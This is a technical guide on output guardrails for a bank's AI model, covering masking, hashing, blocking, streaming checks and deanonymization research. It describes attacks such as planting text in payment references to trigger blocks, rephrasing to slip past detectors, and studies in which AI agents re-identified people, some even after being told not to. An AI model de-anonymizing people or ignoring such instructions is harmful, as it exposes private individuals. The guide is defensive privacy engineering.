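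### Replacing the text and checking the result

A replacement usually changes the length of the text, so the guardrail should start with the last span and work backwards. If it starts at the front and puts {CARD} in place of a 16-digit card number with spaces, every later position is off by 13 characters.

Masking can break structured text. For example, a response in JSON, a common data format, might contain `{"card": 4111111111111111}`. Replacing the digits with an unquoted label makes the JSON invalid. It is safer to parse the response, mask the values inside it and write it out again.

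Presidio's function for structured data returns a number unchanged if it is stored directly in a named field, so a card number stored that way would get through even if a detector had found it. The function also converts every number in a list to text, whether or not it masks anything, so 300 becomes "300".

After replacing the spans, the guardrail should parse structured output again and rerun the detectors. Some detectors can flag the mask itself. AWS notes that its filter can recognise a card number from the last four digits alone, so "card ending in 1111" may trigger it.

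### Five replacements for one sentence

Suppose a bank employee who handles complaints is allowed to know what happened but not who was involved. The assistant writes, "Joan Pike sent Omar Reid £300 on 3 March from card 4111 1111 1111 1111, and Omar Reid disputes the fee." The hashes below are invented.

| Replacement | What the employee reads |
|---|---|
| Typed label | {NAME} sent {NAME} £300 on 3 March from card {CARD}, and {NAME} disputes the fee. |
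| Partial mask | J••• P••• sent O••• R••• £300 on 3 March from card •••• •••• •••• 1111, and O••• R••• disputes the fee. |
| Hash | {NAME 5e1b77c0} sent {NAME a90d3f42} £300 on 3 March from card {CARD c27f84d1}, and {NAME a90d3f42} disputes the fee. |
| Consistent pseudonym | {NAME_1} sent {NAME_2} £300 on 3 March from card {CARD_1}, and {NAME_2} disputes the fee. |
| Generalisation | One customer sent another a few hundred pounds in early March from a debit card, and the recipient disputes the fee. |

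The first four versions keep the amount and the date. If the employee can search the bank's transfers and only one transfer of £300 took place that day, none of those four masks hides anything.

**Typed labels** reveal the least about the masked value. The employee can see what kind of information is missing but can't tell which customer disputes the fee. The label can still disclose information, because a reader who sees {MEDICAL CONDITION} after a customer's name learns that the customer has a medical condition.

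**Partial masks** let people recognise a value they already know. A customer can tell which of their cards the assistant means, and LangChain's *PIIMiddleware*, the documentation of a privacy filter for AI agents, recommends this form for customer-service screens. The fewer digits a mask hides, the easier the value is to guess. The Payment Card Industry Security Standards Council (PCI SSC), which writes the security rules for card data, allows screens to show at most the bank's prefix and the last four digits, unless the business has documented a reason to show more. On a 16-digit card with a six-digit prefix, this hides six digits. The Luhn test rules out nine in ten combinations, leaving 100,000 possible card numbers. With an eight-digit prefix, only 1,000 remain. Short values are even easier to guess, and a four-digit PIN with two digits visible has only 100 possibilities.

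**Hashes** let a program match mentions of the same value, even across conversations. LangChain recommends them for analytics and debugging. The employee sees only a hard-to-read label, and an attacker can reverse the hashes, as the next part explains.

**Consistent pseudonyms** make it clear that Omar Reid disputes the fee. tau-eval's *Source code for tau_eval.models.presidio* adapts a Presidio sample that numbers each value this way. But if {NAME_2} is the same customer in every conversation, a reader can gradually collect his town, employer and salary, so the bank should restart the numbering with each conversation.

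A pseudonym can also be a realistic invented name. *SurrogateShield* (2026) describes a system that puts such substitutes into messages before they go to a language model. In a trial with 100 queries, a Claude model told to recover the original values recovered none. Realistic substitutes are riskier in a response to a person, who can't tell that the name is false and may contact a real customer who shares it.

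**Generalisation** hides the exact amount and date but leaves a sentence that reads normally. The employee can follow the complaint but can't match it to a payment. A language model usually has to do the rewriting and may introduce errors. Someone who knows about the quarrel between Joan Pike and Omar Reid will still recognise it in the rewritten sentence.

Asthana and colleagues choose the replacement by data type. Their system replaces names with pseudonyms and dates with ranges of years. It hashes passport and social security numbers to keep them distinct "without exposing sensitive details", but hashing does expose social security numbers unless the hash uses a secret key.

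### Reversing a hash

A hash function turns a value into a string that looks random. The same input always gives the same output, and nobody knows a practical way to calculate the input from the output of a good hash function. But an attacker can still recover a short number by hashing every possible number and seeing which result matches.

An attacker can recover a US social security number from its plain hash by trying every possible number. The number has nine digits, so there are at most a billion possibilities, and a single graphics card can calculate a billion hashes a second. Staff at the US Federal Trade Commission (2024) also put the time at seconds and warned companies not to call hashed data anonymous.

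If all the bank's cards begin with the same six digits, a sixteen-digit card number also has only a billion candidates. Ten digits are unknown, and the Luhn test determines one of them from the rest.

LangChain's hash strategy has this weakness. Its code, which Supermodel Tools reproduces, applies SHA-256 without a key and keeps the first eight hexadecimal digits. Shortening the hash gives little protection, because eight digits allow about 4.3 billion results. An attacker who hashed a billion candidate card numbers would expect an average of 0.23 false matches, and in about four cases out of five the true number would be the only match.

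Masking the same card number in two ways can make it easier to recover. If a log contains the hash and a chat shows the last four digits, an attacker who knows the prefix has only 100,000 candidates to try. The card industry's guidance, in a copy published by WithPCI, calls rebuilding a card number from its truncated and hashed versions a "relatively trivial effort". The simplest remedy, according to PCI SSC (2025), is not to store both versions.

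One common defence is a salt, random text that the system adds to the value before hashing it. IAPP's *De-identification 101*, a guide for lawyers, explains that a salt defeats dictionaries of hashes prepared in advance. But an attacker who obtains both the salt and the hash can try the billion candidates again. To prevent this, the added value must stay secret, which makes it a key. PCI SSC (2023) requires a key, after 31 March 2025, for any hash used to make stored card numbers unreadable. LangChain's unkeyed hash therefore isn't suitable for card numbers in logs.

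Recent versions of Presidio add a random salt by default when hashing, so the same name gets a different hash each time and its mentions can no longer be linked by hash. To link them, an operator has to supply a fixed salt and keep it secret. A card number also gets different hashes with and without spaces, so the guardrail should put numbers in one format before hashing them.

### What over-masking costs

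A low threshold has little downside only if each wrong mask does little harm, since there can be many of them. If every response contains five harmless numbers and the guardrail has a 2% chance of masking each one, about one response in ten loses at least one of them.

Masking does the most damage in code. AWS's filter also looks for personal data in program code, including variable names and text between quotation marks. Suppose the bank's assistant helps a business customer connect their accounting software, and its sample code contains 127.0.0.1, the standard address for the user's own computer. If the guardrail replaces the address with {IP_ADDRESS}, the code still parses but can't connect, so a check that only parses the output would miss the problem. The bank needs a list of values that the guardrail never masks, including this address and the bank's own phone number and web pages.

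Loose patterns damage ordinary text too. Traefik notes that a pattern for "credit" or "card" also matches part of "wildcard". It also warns against treating every string of 20 or more letters and digits as a secret, because long identifiers and images encoded as text also match. In a sample from LiteLLM, Presidio masks a number introduced as a zip code and labels it a US driver's licence, which misinforms the reader about what was there.

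Masking one number in a sum can cause errors in later calculations, and it can also fail to hide the number. Suppose the assistant lists fees of 1450 and 300 and a total of 1750, and a detector masks the 1450 because it mistakes it for a PIN. A program that adds up the remaining fees gets 300 instead of 1750. If the 1450 really was confidential, perhaps because it was someone's pay, the reader can still work it out by subtracting 300 from 1750.

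Identical labels also make references ambiguous, as with {NAME} above. In Microsoft's documentation, an operator replaces every name with "BIP", so "My name is Bond, James Bond" becomes "My name is BIP, BIP". If two customers in a complaint get the same label, an employee could refund the wrong one.

### Masking in Bedrock, OpenAI Guardrails and LangChain

The main products differ in what they can do to a response, and all three can leave the original value somewhere else.

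| Product | Actions on a response | Default | Where the original value can remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Bedrock Guardrails | Mask, block or only report, chosen for each data type | The operator chooses | The trace; the log of requests to the model |
| OpenAI Guardrails | Block | Masking, which doesn't work for responses | The check's result |
| LangChain | Typed label, partial mask, hash or block | No check of responses | The error message object after a block, in the JavaScript version |

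Bedrock allows different actions for prompts and responses. Its filter skips tool-call arguments, tool results and tool descriptions, so a bank whose assistant writes files or sends emails has to check all of these separately.

OpenAI's check can't mask responses, so OpenAI tells developers to set it to block at the output stage. Blocking is off by default, so a developer who copies the input configuration to the output stage gets a check that doesn't work as expected. Similarly, Databricks redacts personal data before the model call, while its blocking covers both requests and responses.

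LangChain has built-in detectors for email addresses, card numbers, IP addresses, URLs and MAC addresses. Developers must add their own detectors for names and phone numbers, and they must turn on output checking. With checking on, LangChain now masks streamed text and tool-call arguments in the event stream that an application reads. The tool itself may not receive masked arguments, so developers should test this.

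Traefik's gateway has a narrower gap. For one of the OpenAI formats it supports, it reads the arguments of ordinary function calls but not those of "custom" tool calls. Coding agents such as Codex use custom calls to run shell commands, so a password in a command would pass unchecked.

The bank must also protect the records that its guardrail creates. Bedrock's trace, a report on what the guardrail found, contains the original value in a field called `match`. AWS includes this value so that the application can use the finding. If the bank logs requests to the model, the log also keeps each one complete and unmasked. A request may include customer records that the application retrieved, so Joan Pike's card number can end up in the log even if the guardrail masks it in the response.

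OpenAI's check returns the values it found in a list called `detected_entities`. LangChain's JavaScript package includes the matched text in the error that reports a block, so a routine error log could store it. The bank should remove these fields before it saves anything, and record only the data type, position, score and action. AWS recommends a separate masking feature for its logs. LiteLLM offers a mode that masks the logged copy and leaves the response unchanged, which is useful if Daniel may see his own details but the engineers reading the logs may not.

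### What masked text still reveals

In 2022, Pilán, Lison and colleagues published the Text Anonymization Benchmark, a collection of court cases in which people marked the passages to hide. It tests whether software hides the same passages. Newer studies give the masked text to a language model and test whether the model can still identify the person it describes.

Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, repeated a well-known attack on film ratings that Netflix had released without names. When given the least information about each person, AI agents identified 79.2% of the people, compared with 56.0% for a classical matching method. In a second test, agents sometimes linked records to individuals while doing another task, without being asked to identify anyone.

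*AgentDoxx* (Wen and Li, 2026) contains the most detailed test of masking. Wen and Li chose 822 people who had introduced themselves in a Reddit forum and linked to pages about their work. A language model turned facts from those pages into invented interviews about using AI at work. Wen and Li removed names and other direct identifiers, then told AI agents to identify the speaker using up to ten web searches, which excluded results from the forum.

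To compare defences, they used 143 interviews and twelve attackers, one of which had no web search. These are the shares of speakers whom the attackers correctly named:

| Further change to the interviews | Characters changed | Average attacker | Best attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 75.1% | 97.2% |
| Presidio masks named entities | 0.42% | 62.0% | 85.3% |
| Presidio, then a paraphrase | 1.50% | 45.9% | 65.7% |
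| Redaction based on earlier attacks | 2.64% | 35.1% | 55.9% |
| Plausible false details | 0.85% | 34.2% | 56.6% |

Presidio had little left to mask. People could usually be identified by a job combined with a project and a period of time, described in ordinary words that no entity recogniser would flag. Kimi K3, an open-weight model, was the best attacker on the Presidio version and named 85.3% of speakers. Wen and Li give the same figure for the share of speakers named by at least one of the twelve attackers. The true share is higher if any of the other eleven named a speaker that Kimi K3 missed.

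These percentages overstate the risk for most people. Wen and Li chose the 143 interviews from those in which at least one attacker had already succeeded. Across all 822, the best models named about 48% of the speakers. Everyone in the study had also put their work online. Wen and Li also examined 1,250 real interviews that Anthropic had released without names. They found 43 matches (3.4%) that survived several rounds of checking, but they had no list of true identities to confirm the matches.

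The risk is higher for people with published work. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026) used agents that search the web and compare sources. Wen and Li report that its method identified 9 of 33 scientists from the same real interviews.

An attacker can also tell fairly well which guesses to trust. For the six strongest models with web search, 89% to 97% of the names they gave with high confidence were correct. Even without web search, three open-weight models named 15% to 28% of the 822 speakers from what they had learned in training.

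The two strongest defences in the table would be hard to use at the bank. The first, redaction, uses a small model that Wen and Li trained on records of earlier attacks to find revealing passages. It removed about six times as much text as Presidio, and they haven't shown that it works on other groups of people or against new attackers. The second, adding false details, stopped every attacker on 44 of the 143 interviews, but some models detected the contradictions and disregarded them as transcription errors. A bank also can't put false information in its responses.

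Wen and Li also told the attacking models not to identify anyone. The models still named someone in 727 of 1,716 attempts. In 58% of the remaining attempts, they left out the name but described the person in detail. One answer described a research fellow in biochemical engineering, including both institutions and an unusual type of lectureship. This is a realistic failure for an output guardrail, because a name detector would find nothing to mask and would release the description.

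Most of the bank's customers have less information about them online than these speakers do, so a web search would probably identify fewer of them. But the reader of a leaked response may be a neighbour or colleague who doesn't need to search. Anyone who lives in the village could identify the customer from "the vet in the village who remortgaged in March".

After masking, a guardrail can test whether the remaining text still reveals who it is about. *Anonymization and Information Loss* (2025) describes a system for company documents that asks a language model to name the company, its industry and the date from the masked text. The system accepts the text only if the model gets both the company and the date wrong. Otherwise, it processes the text further. This test would be less reliable for private individuals, because a model that has never heard of someone will fail to name them even if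 their neighbours could.

The bank has better data for the test because it can search its own records for customers who match the details left in the response, such as a town, an occupation and the date of a loan. If thousands match, the masks are probably enough against a reader who knows only those details. If only one customer matches, the guardrail also has to generalise or remove some of the details.

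## Warning, holding or blocking, and when masking is not enough

Some responses are still risky after masking, and others are risky but contain nothing specific to mask. In either case, the guardrail can show a notice, hold the response for a person to review, or block it.

### A notice beside the text

A notice can't undo a leak, so it helps only if someone can still act on it. At the bank, that could be an employee who checks a response before delivery, or one who is allowed to read a customer's data and is about to forward it to someone who isn't.

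*Safety Nudges* (Elangovan, Wedgwood and colleagues, 2026) tested notices that appear next to a finished answer. For two weeks, 45 people used ChatGPT or Claude with a browser extension. Once an answer was complete, the extension used a second model to check it for problems such as invented facts, overconfidence or mishandled private information. It hid the findings in the first week and showed them as a coloured label under the answer in the second week. It flagged about 44% of the answers that week.

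Nearly all participants said the tool had made them more aware of possible harms, but their behaviour barely changed. They asked for a source, checked a claim or objected after 8.7% of the hidden flags and 10.8% of the visible ones, a difference that could be due to chance. The flags may also have made people less careful with unflagged answers. One participant felt more comfortable trusting answers without a flag, and participants reported looking for alternative viewpoints less often in the second week. An employee who relies on such flags might forward a card number that the tool missed without reading the text.

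Most of the flags concerned reliability. Participants rated only 18 notices about private information and called 8 of them helpful, so the study is better evidence about notices in general than about leaks.

Older research on browsers shows that warnings work much better when they interrupt people than when they appear alongside the content. *Adapting Security Warnings to Counter Online Disinformation* (2020) cites an experiment in which 79% of participants turned back at an interrupting warning, compared with 13% at one shown alongside the content. In a test with real phishing emails, *Revisiting Email Spoofing Attacks* (2018) found that a security cue reduced the click rate only from 48.9% to 37.2%.

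Even full-page warnings vary greatly in how often users ignore them. Akhawe and Felt (2013), in *Alice in Warningland*, recorded more than 25 million of them in Firefox and Chrome. Users continued past 9% to 23% of the warnings about malware and phishing sites. When the browser couldn't verify a site's identity, they continued past 33% of Firefox's warnings and 70.2% of Chrome's. Firefox's warning took three clicks to dismiss and Chrome's took one, which may explain part of the difference. False alarms probably matter too, because a harmless but badly configured site could trigger an identity warning, whereas the malware and phishing warnings were almost always right.

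People also get used to warnings quickly. *Revisiting the Design Agenda for Privacy Notices and Security Warnings* (2023) describes a brain-imaging experiment in which the response to a security warning weakened by the second showing and kept falling with each repetition.

### Prompts that an employee can override

A guardrail can interrupt an employee who is about to forward a response. The best figures on such interruptions come from Cyberhaven, which sells the software. Galbraith (2024), in *Improve security with instant feedback*, reports the company's data on three million workers, covering 20 days before a new policy and 60 days after it. Risky actions fell by 73% when a pop-up warned employees but let them proceed, by 88% when the software blocked the action and explained why, and not at all when only the security team received an alert.

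The companies chose their own policies, so those that blocked may have differed from those that only warned. Some employees may have switched to channels that the software didn't monitor. Still, a 73% drop is far larger than anything Elangovan and colleagues saw. Two likely reasons are that the pop-up concerned something the employee was doing and that employees knew their employer was watching.

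People override a prompt more readily when it contradicts a choice they have already made. In *This PIN Can Be Easily Guessed* (2020), 19 of 28 people kept their new phone PIN after seeing a dismissible warning about it. A company can make overriding harder. Under one setting in Microsoft's *Policy Tips in Exchange Online*, senders must give a justification and are then informed that the organisation will audit the action.

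The prompt should also offer a safer version of the text. In *Disclose with Care* (2026), people could edit their answers after an interview with a chatbot. Those who received specific suggestions from an AI left far less personal data in their answers than those who edited without help, some of whom added personal details. Both groups felt similarly comfortable with the result. A button that removes the customer's card number before forwarding is therefore likely to work better for the bank's employee than a reminder to check for sensitive data.

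In some channels, such as Teams chats, messages appear immediately, so there is no good moment to ask the user. For these chats, Microsoft lists hiding the sensitive information as the protective action.

### Holding a response for review

To decide quickly, a reviewer needs to see the response with the suspicious parts highlighted, who will read it, and what that person is allowed to see. The reviewer doesn't always need the full values. A label such as "card number belonging to another customer" is enough to justify masking the number, and it avoids showing the number to one more person.

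The bank also has to decide what happens when nobody reviews a response in time. Releasing it anyway would lead to leaks when reviewers fall behind, so the system should send a masked version if that version's risk score is low enough and otherwise block the response. At the costs used earlier, employees would read nearly 1,500 responses a day. At 30 seconds each, that is about 12.5 hours of work, and queues would form at busy times because customers don't spread their questions evenly over the day.

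With about 14 harmless responses for every leak, reviewers would also get used to clicking "release". Akhawe and Felt likewise found that people paid less attention to warnings they saw more often. The bank can reduce the repetition by grouping similar cases. If the guardrail holds 200 responses a day because they contain the same branch phone number, one decision to allow that number removes all 200 from the queue.

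### What to send instead of a blocked response

When the guardrail blocks a response, the application has to send another message in its place. Algolia, which sells search and AI tools, uses "I cannot provide this response" by default and recommends replacing it with a message that guides the user towards questions the assistant can answer. A default such as "Blocked due to policy violation" is worse when the response was blocked because of a leak, since it sounds as if the customer did something wrong when the fault was in the model's answer.

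*When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 599 people on whether giving a reason makes refusals more satisfactory. Each participant rated 18 answers, some of them false. The AI refused twice in some groups and four times in others, with or without a short reason, such as not having found enough relevant information. With two refusals, giving a reason raised satisfaction with the refusals from 1.23 to 1.91 on a scale from 1 to 5. With four, the rise from 1.24 to 1.41 was small enough to be due to chance. Most of the bank's customers would rarely have an answer blocked, but someone who manages a joint account or a relative's affairs might have several blocked, and for them a better message may not be enough.

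Participants also preferred false answers to refusals, even though they recognised the false answers as less accurate. If the bank set its thresholds by customer ratings, it would therefore tend to block too little.

Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Them Down Easy!*, tested several ways of refusing on 480 participants. Flat refusals did worst, refusals with an explanation did somewhat better, and partial answers, which gave general information without the details requested, did best. Partial answers reduced positive ratings by less than half as much as flat refusals did. This supports masking a response, or answering the harmless part of a question, where that is safe.

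But the partial answers in this study were deliberately vague and didn't indicate that anything was missing. A bank customer could mistake such an answer for a complete one and miss a payment. The participants were also acting out motives the researchers had assigned. They liked full answers best even when the motive was harmful.

A reasonable message for Daniel would be: "I can't show this answer here. You can see the status of your transfer under Payments, or call us." It gives him a next step without describing what the guardrail found.

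### Regenerating the answer and changing the history

Instead of sending a fixed message, the application can ask the model to try again. This is risky if the information that caused the leak is still in the model's context. Suppose a fraction $q$ of the attempts repeat something from another customer's record, and the guardrail misses a fraction $m$ of those leaks, independently each time. If the application keeps trying until an answer passes, and the guardrail never stops a harmless one, the probability that the reader receives a leak is

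$$\frac{qm}{1 - q(1-m)}$$

With $q$ = 0.9 and $m$ = 0.05, a single attempt delivers a leak 4.5% of the time. Allowing up to three attempts raises this to 11.6%, and unlimited attempts raise it to 31%, because the detector may miss a leak on each retry. If the application first removes the record from the context and $q$ falls to 0.01, even unlimited attempts deliver a leak only about 0.05% of the time.

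Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* recommends trying another Anthropic model when the company's classifiers stop a response, because sending the same request to the same model usually produces another refusal. Switching can help when one model's classifiers are too strict for a harmless question. It doesn't solve the bank's problem, because a second model with the same customer record in its context can also leak that record.

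According to Anthropic, the application must also remove or rephrase the turn that caused a refusal, or clear the conversation history, because otherwise the refusals continue. Strands Agents, a toolkit for building AI agents, overwrites the user's input in the history when an Amazon Bedrock guardrail intervenes, so that the same text doesn't block follow-up questions.

Overwriting the input makes sense when the question is harmful, but Daniel's question was harmless. The leak came from a database record, which would stay in the history if the application changed only his message. The bank should keep his question, delete the recipient's record from the history and replace the blocked response with a neutral note. If the blocked text stayed, Daniel could ask the assistant to summarise its last answer, and the summary might pass the detector that caught the original.

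The bank's engineers can also fail to notice blocks. Anthropic's interface returns a refusal as a successful response, not as an error, so a dashboard that counts only errors would show no change if a guardrail suddenly started blocking every tenth answer.

### Three sensitive spans

Suppose a response contains a customer's name, card number and address, and the detector finds each with a probability of 0.95, independently of the others. With masking, the probability that at least one detail stays visible is

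$$1 - 0.95^3 = 14.3\%$$

If the guardrail instead blocks the whole response whenever it finds any of the three, the leak gets through only when it misses them all:

$$0.05^3 = 0.0125\%$$

That is one response in 8,000, compared with one in seven for masking. Masking fails more often as the number of details in a response grows, and with ten it leaves at least one visible in 40% of cases.

The harm differs by a smaller factor than these percentages do, because a failed mask usually exposes one detail and a failed block exposes all three. Masking leaves an average of 0.15 details visible per response, 400 times as many as the 0.000375 that blocking leaves.

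The assumption of independence matters much more. If the three details come from one badly formatted table or are written in a language the detector handles poorly, it may miss all three. Suppose that in a share $\rho$ of responses the detector finds either all three details or none, while in the rest it finds each independently. The detector still has a 5% chance of missing each detail, and $\rho$ is also the correlation between any two misses.

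| Correlation $\rho$ | Masking leaves at least one detail visible | Blocking lets the response through |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14.3% | 0.0125% |
| 0.1 | 13.3% | 0.51% |
| 0.5 | 9.6% | 2.5% |
| 1 | 5% | 5% |

A correlation of only 0.1 between misses makes blocking fail 41 times as often. It makes masking slightly better, because the same number of misses falls on fewer responses. In Yang's test of agent actions, the misses of the two language models had a correlation of about 0.44. Those models were two detectors judging the same case, but one detector reading three details from the same record could easily make errors that are just as correlated.

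The bank can get much of the benefit of blocking and still send the rest of the response. When the detector finds one of Joan Pike's details, the guardrail can look up her record and search the response for the others. If they appear in a form the search can match, masking fails only when the detector misses all three details, just as blocking does. The lookup also helps with false hits, because a sixteen-digit number that matches no customer's card is less likely to be a leak.

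### The price of a false hit

Blocking on any hit is expensive because a harmless response can contain many things that look sensitive. In the earlier example, each response contains five harmless numbers, each with a 2% chance of a false hit. At the bank, blocking on any hit would withhold about 9,560 harmless responses a day, which would cost £95,600 at £10 each. Masking would wrongly hide 9,950 numbers a day, which would cost about £5,000 at £0.50 each.

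If each of the 500 leaking responses per day contains three sensitive details, masking leaves 75 details visible, which costs £7,500 if each costs £100. Blocking leaves almost none visible, but masking is still much cheaper overall, at £12,500 compared with £95,600.

Blocking becomes the cheaper choice when each visible detail costs more than about £1,200, or about £2,400 with a correlation of 0.5. An address, at £200, is well below both thresholds, and a password, at £20,000, is far above them. A detector with fewer false hits would lower the thresholds, so the bank should calculate them separately for each data type.

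### A rule for choosing

After removing from the findings everything the reader is entitled to see, the guardrail can decide as follows:

1. If the detector finds data that is too costly to risk a partial miss, block the response.
2. If the harm lies in particular spans, and the rest would be useful and safe without them, mask those spans.
3. Score the text again exactly as the reader would receive it.
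4. Block the response if the remaining risk is above the block threshold, hold it if the risk is in the warn band, and otherwise release it.

The second score is necessary because masking may have missed a span, and because the remaining details may still identify someone. Here is how the rule handles four invented cases, with the bank's original thresholds of 0.30 and 0.80:

| Response | What masking would leave | Score after masking | Action |
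|---|---|---|---|
| Help with a standing order, ending with an employee's private email address | The complete instructions | 0.004 | Mask and release |
| Set-up instructions containing a private key | The instructions, and perhaps part of the key | Not needed | Block |
| A paraphrase of a confidential merger plan | The whole plan | 0.90 | Block |
| A summary of a customer's illness, for an employee handling a request to delay loan payments | The illness, the village and the job | 0.40 | Hold |

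The email address is the easy case, because the customer loses nothing by not seeing it.

Masking can fail on the private key, even though the key also sits in one span. Keys often run over many lines, and a detector that stops at the first line break leaves most of the key readable. For some kinds of key, a large enough part is sufficient to reconstruct the rest. Even if the guardrail blocks the response, the bank should replace the key, because it has already been in the model's context and perhaps in its logs.

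The merger plan might appear as "The two northern lenders will answer to one board by summer." Like the earlier sentence about leaving the northern towns, this one leaks the plan through its overall meaning, so masking enough words to hide the plan would leave nothing worth sending. The rule works here only because the guard model detected the plan. If the model had no information about the merger and scored the sentence 0.05, the guardrail would release it.

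How to handle the medical summary depends most on who reads it. If the customer asks about her own request, the guardrail has no reason to mask anything. The employee needs to know that she can't work until June, but probably doesn't need the diagnosis. Even without her name, a rare illness, a small village and an unusual job could identify her to a neighbour who works at the bank. A reviewer can replace these details with "unable to work until June for medical reasons", which neither masking nor blocking can do.

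### What a refusal can reveal

Blocking can disclose information too. Database researchers studied this problem long before language models existed. Suppose a database answers questions about groups of employees but must not reveal any individual's salary. Someone learns that three people earn £150,000 in total, then asks for the highest of the three salaries. If the highest is £50,000, all three must earn exactly £50,000, so the database refuses to answer. If the highest were more than £50,000, the database would have answered, because the person asking still couldn't tell who earns what. The refusal therefore reveals all three salaries.

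*Statistical Database Auditing Without Query Denial Threat* notes that denials release information and can themselves cause disclosure. UT Austin's lecture *Query Auditing* covers one remedy, a "simulatable" auditor, which decides whether to refuse using only the questions and the answers it has already given, without looking at the true answer. The person asking could have worked out the decision in advance, so a refusal gives them no new information.

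The bank has the same problem if Daniel asks whether it is investigating Joan Pike. The assistant might truthfully answer "no" if there is no investigation, but the guardrail blocks the answer if there is one, so Daniel can infer the investigation from the block. Output guardrails are especially prone to this because whether they block depends on the answer. The bank should refuse such questions before the model writes anything, based only on the question and who is asking. "I can't discuss other customers' accounts" is a good message because it gives a reason, which people prefer, and is true whether or not an investigation exists.

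Technical details can reveal more than the wording. The sample result in Infor's *Use Bedrock Guardrails with the /messages and /prompt endpoints* includes the type of violation and has separate fields for whether the input or the output triggered the block. A sample error in LiteLLM's *Bedrock Guardrails* contains the guardrail's assessment. Developers need these details to fix problems, but the application shouldn't pass them to the customer. If Daniel could see that his input was fine but the output contained a card number, he would know that the assistant had access to one. He might then rephrase his question until the detector missed the number.

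The delay caused by holding a response can reveal information. If answers normally take three seconds and only questions about people under investigation take ten minutes, customers may notice the pattern.

### Planted text that triggers a block

An attacker can also make the guardrail block legitimate responses, much as a comment planted on a blog post can make a web firewall block the post for everyone. OWASP CRS advises website owners who are unsure to test for this before enabling its response rules, and owners can also switch those rules off. The CRS team judges that leaks and hidden remote-control programs on a server generally do more damage than such attacks.

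For the bank, an obvious place to plant text is the reference field of a payment. Someone could send Daniel a penny with a reference that looks like a password, without needing access to his account. Each time he asked about his recent transactions, the model would include the reference and the guardrail would block the list. If the same text were in a help article that the assistant uses for everyone, the guardrail could block answers to thousands of customers.

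Masking limits the damage, since the guardrail would hide the strange reference and deliver the other transactions. This is another reason to block only on findings that software can verify. A check on whether a string is one of the bank's actual passwords or keys would let the fake one through. The guardrail should also record where the text that triggered a block came from. If the same payment reference causes fifty blocks, the cause is probably an attack or a faulty pattern, and the bank can remove the reference from the model's input while it investigates.

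### Blocking or masking highly sensitive data

Two security companies give different advice about these settings in Amazon Bedrock. Datadog's *Bedrock Agent Guardrails should have the Sensitive Information filter enabled* requires the guardrail to block highly sensitive personal data rather than mask it. Prowler's *Amazon Bedrock guardrail blocks or masks sensitive information* recommends blocking for high-risk disclosures and masking where the reader needs the context. Its sample command masks email addresses.

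Datadog's main reason is to keep sensitive data out of logs. That is a weak reason to block a response, because a log of complete requests contains the customer's record whatever the guardrail does with the answer.

The numbers above are a better argument for Datadog's rule. When one missed detail can cost thousands of pounds, a one-in-seven chance of leaving something visible is too high, and blocking is justified despite its false alarms. This applies to passwords and private keys, but much less to a customer's address, where a strict rule would mostly withhold useful answers and Prowler's advice is better. For a card number, the choice depends on what the guardrail can check. If it checks each candidate against the bank's own records and then searches for the customer's other details, masking is probably good enough. If it has only a pattern and a name recogniser, the bank has more reason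 to block.

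## Guarding a response while it is being streamed

Most chat applications stream responses, showing the text while the model is still generating it. A guardrail that waits for the complete response leaves the customer looking at an empty screen, but if it checks the text as it streams, the customer may read part of a leak before the guardrail detects it.

Suppose the bank's assistant writes Joan Pike's card number to Daniel, and the number arrives in three chunks:

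| Chunk | Text | Digits Daniel has seen so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | `(card 4111 1` | 5 |
| 2 | `111 1111` | 12 |
| 3 | ` 1111) is on hold` | 16 |

No chunk contains all sixteen digits, so a card pattern matches nothing if the guardrail checks each chunk separately. If the guardrail joins the chunks, the pattern matches when the third chunk arrives. The guardrail can still withhold the last four digits, but Daniel has already seen the other twelve, and the Luhn test leaves only 1,000 possible endings. To mask the whole number, the guardrail has to hold back text that does not yet match the pattern.

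### Four ways to check a stream

The methods differ in how much text they hold back. This comparison assumes a model that writes 50 tokens per second, with 500 tokens per response, 20 tokens per sentence and about four characters per token. It excludes the time the detectors take to run.

| Method | Wait before text appears | What can reach the reader even if the detectors make no mistakes | Possible actions |
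|---|---|---|---|
| Full buffering | 10 seconds | Nothing | Mask, hold or block |
| Sentence buffering | 0.4 seconds | The first sentences of a leak that spreads over several | Mask within the waiting sentence, or cut off |
| Sliding window that withholds the last 40 characters | 0.2 seconds | The start of a leak longer than the window | Mask spans that fit in the window, or cut off |
| Scoring every token, with nothing held back | None | Everything up to the alarm | Cut off |

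The wait for the first words is the number of tokens held back divided by the generation speed. A buffer of 100 tokens delays them by 2 seconds at 50 tokens a second, and by 5 seconds at 20. The customer waits only once, because the text then flows at normal speed, 100 tokens behind the model. When the model finishes, the guardrail checks the last 100 tokens and releases them together.

With such a buffer, a 160-token answer would start to appear after 2 seconds and be complete after 3.2. With full buffering, the whole answer would appear after 3.2 seconds. The bank may as well buffer short answers like this in full, which also lets it mask any part of the response or hold it for an employee.

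A sliding window has to be at least as long as the longest span it should mask. A card number with spaces takes 19 characters and an international account number up to 34, but a private key can run to thousands. For keys, the guardrail should stop releasing text as soon as it detects the opening header. The window should be longer for names because an entity recogniser may need the words that follow to tell a person from a company.

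Sentence buffering gives a guard model more context. *SentGuard* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a guard that checks each piece of text while the model writes the next one. In the paper's simulation, responses averaged 160 tokens in 16 pieces, and each check took 36 milliseconds. Pausing the model for every check added 576 milliseconds in total. Checking in parallel added 36 milliseconds at speeds of up to 160 tokens a second, because each check finished before the next piece was ready. At 320 tokens a second, it added 102.5 milliseconds.

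The pieces end at punctuation marks, which can cause problems for span detectors. For example, a rule that treats every full stop as the end of a sentence would split joan.pike@example.com into three pieces. Tables and code may contain no sentence endings, so the buffer also needs a maximum length.

Tool calls are easier to guard than text shown to a reader. A call to send an email has no effect until the application runs it, so the guardrail can check the complete arguments first with little noticeable delay.

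### Why long responses cause more false alarms

When a guard scores every token, the probability of a false alarm grows with the length of the response, just as it grows with the number of detectors. If each of the $n$ tokens in a harmless response has an independent probability $q$ of crossing the threshold, the probability of at least one false alarm is $1 - (1-q)^n$.

With $q$ = 0.1%, a response of 100 tokens has a 9.5% chance of a false alarm, and one of 500 tokens has a 39% chance. To keep the chance at 1% for 500 tokens, $q$ would have to be about 0.002%.

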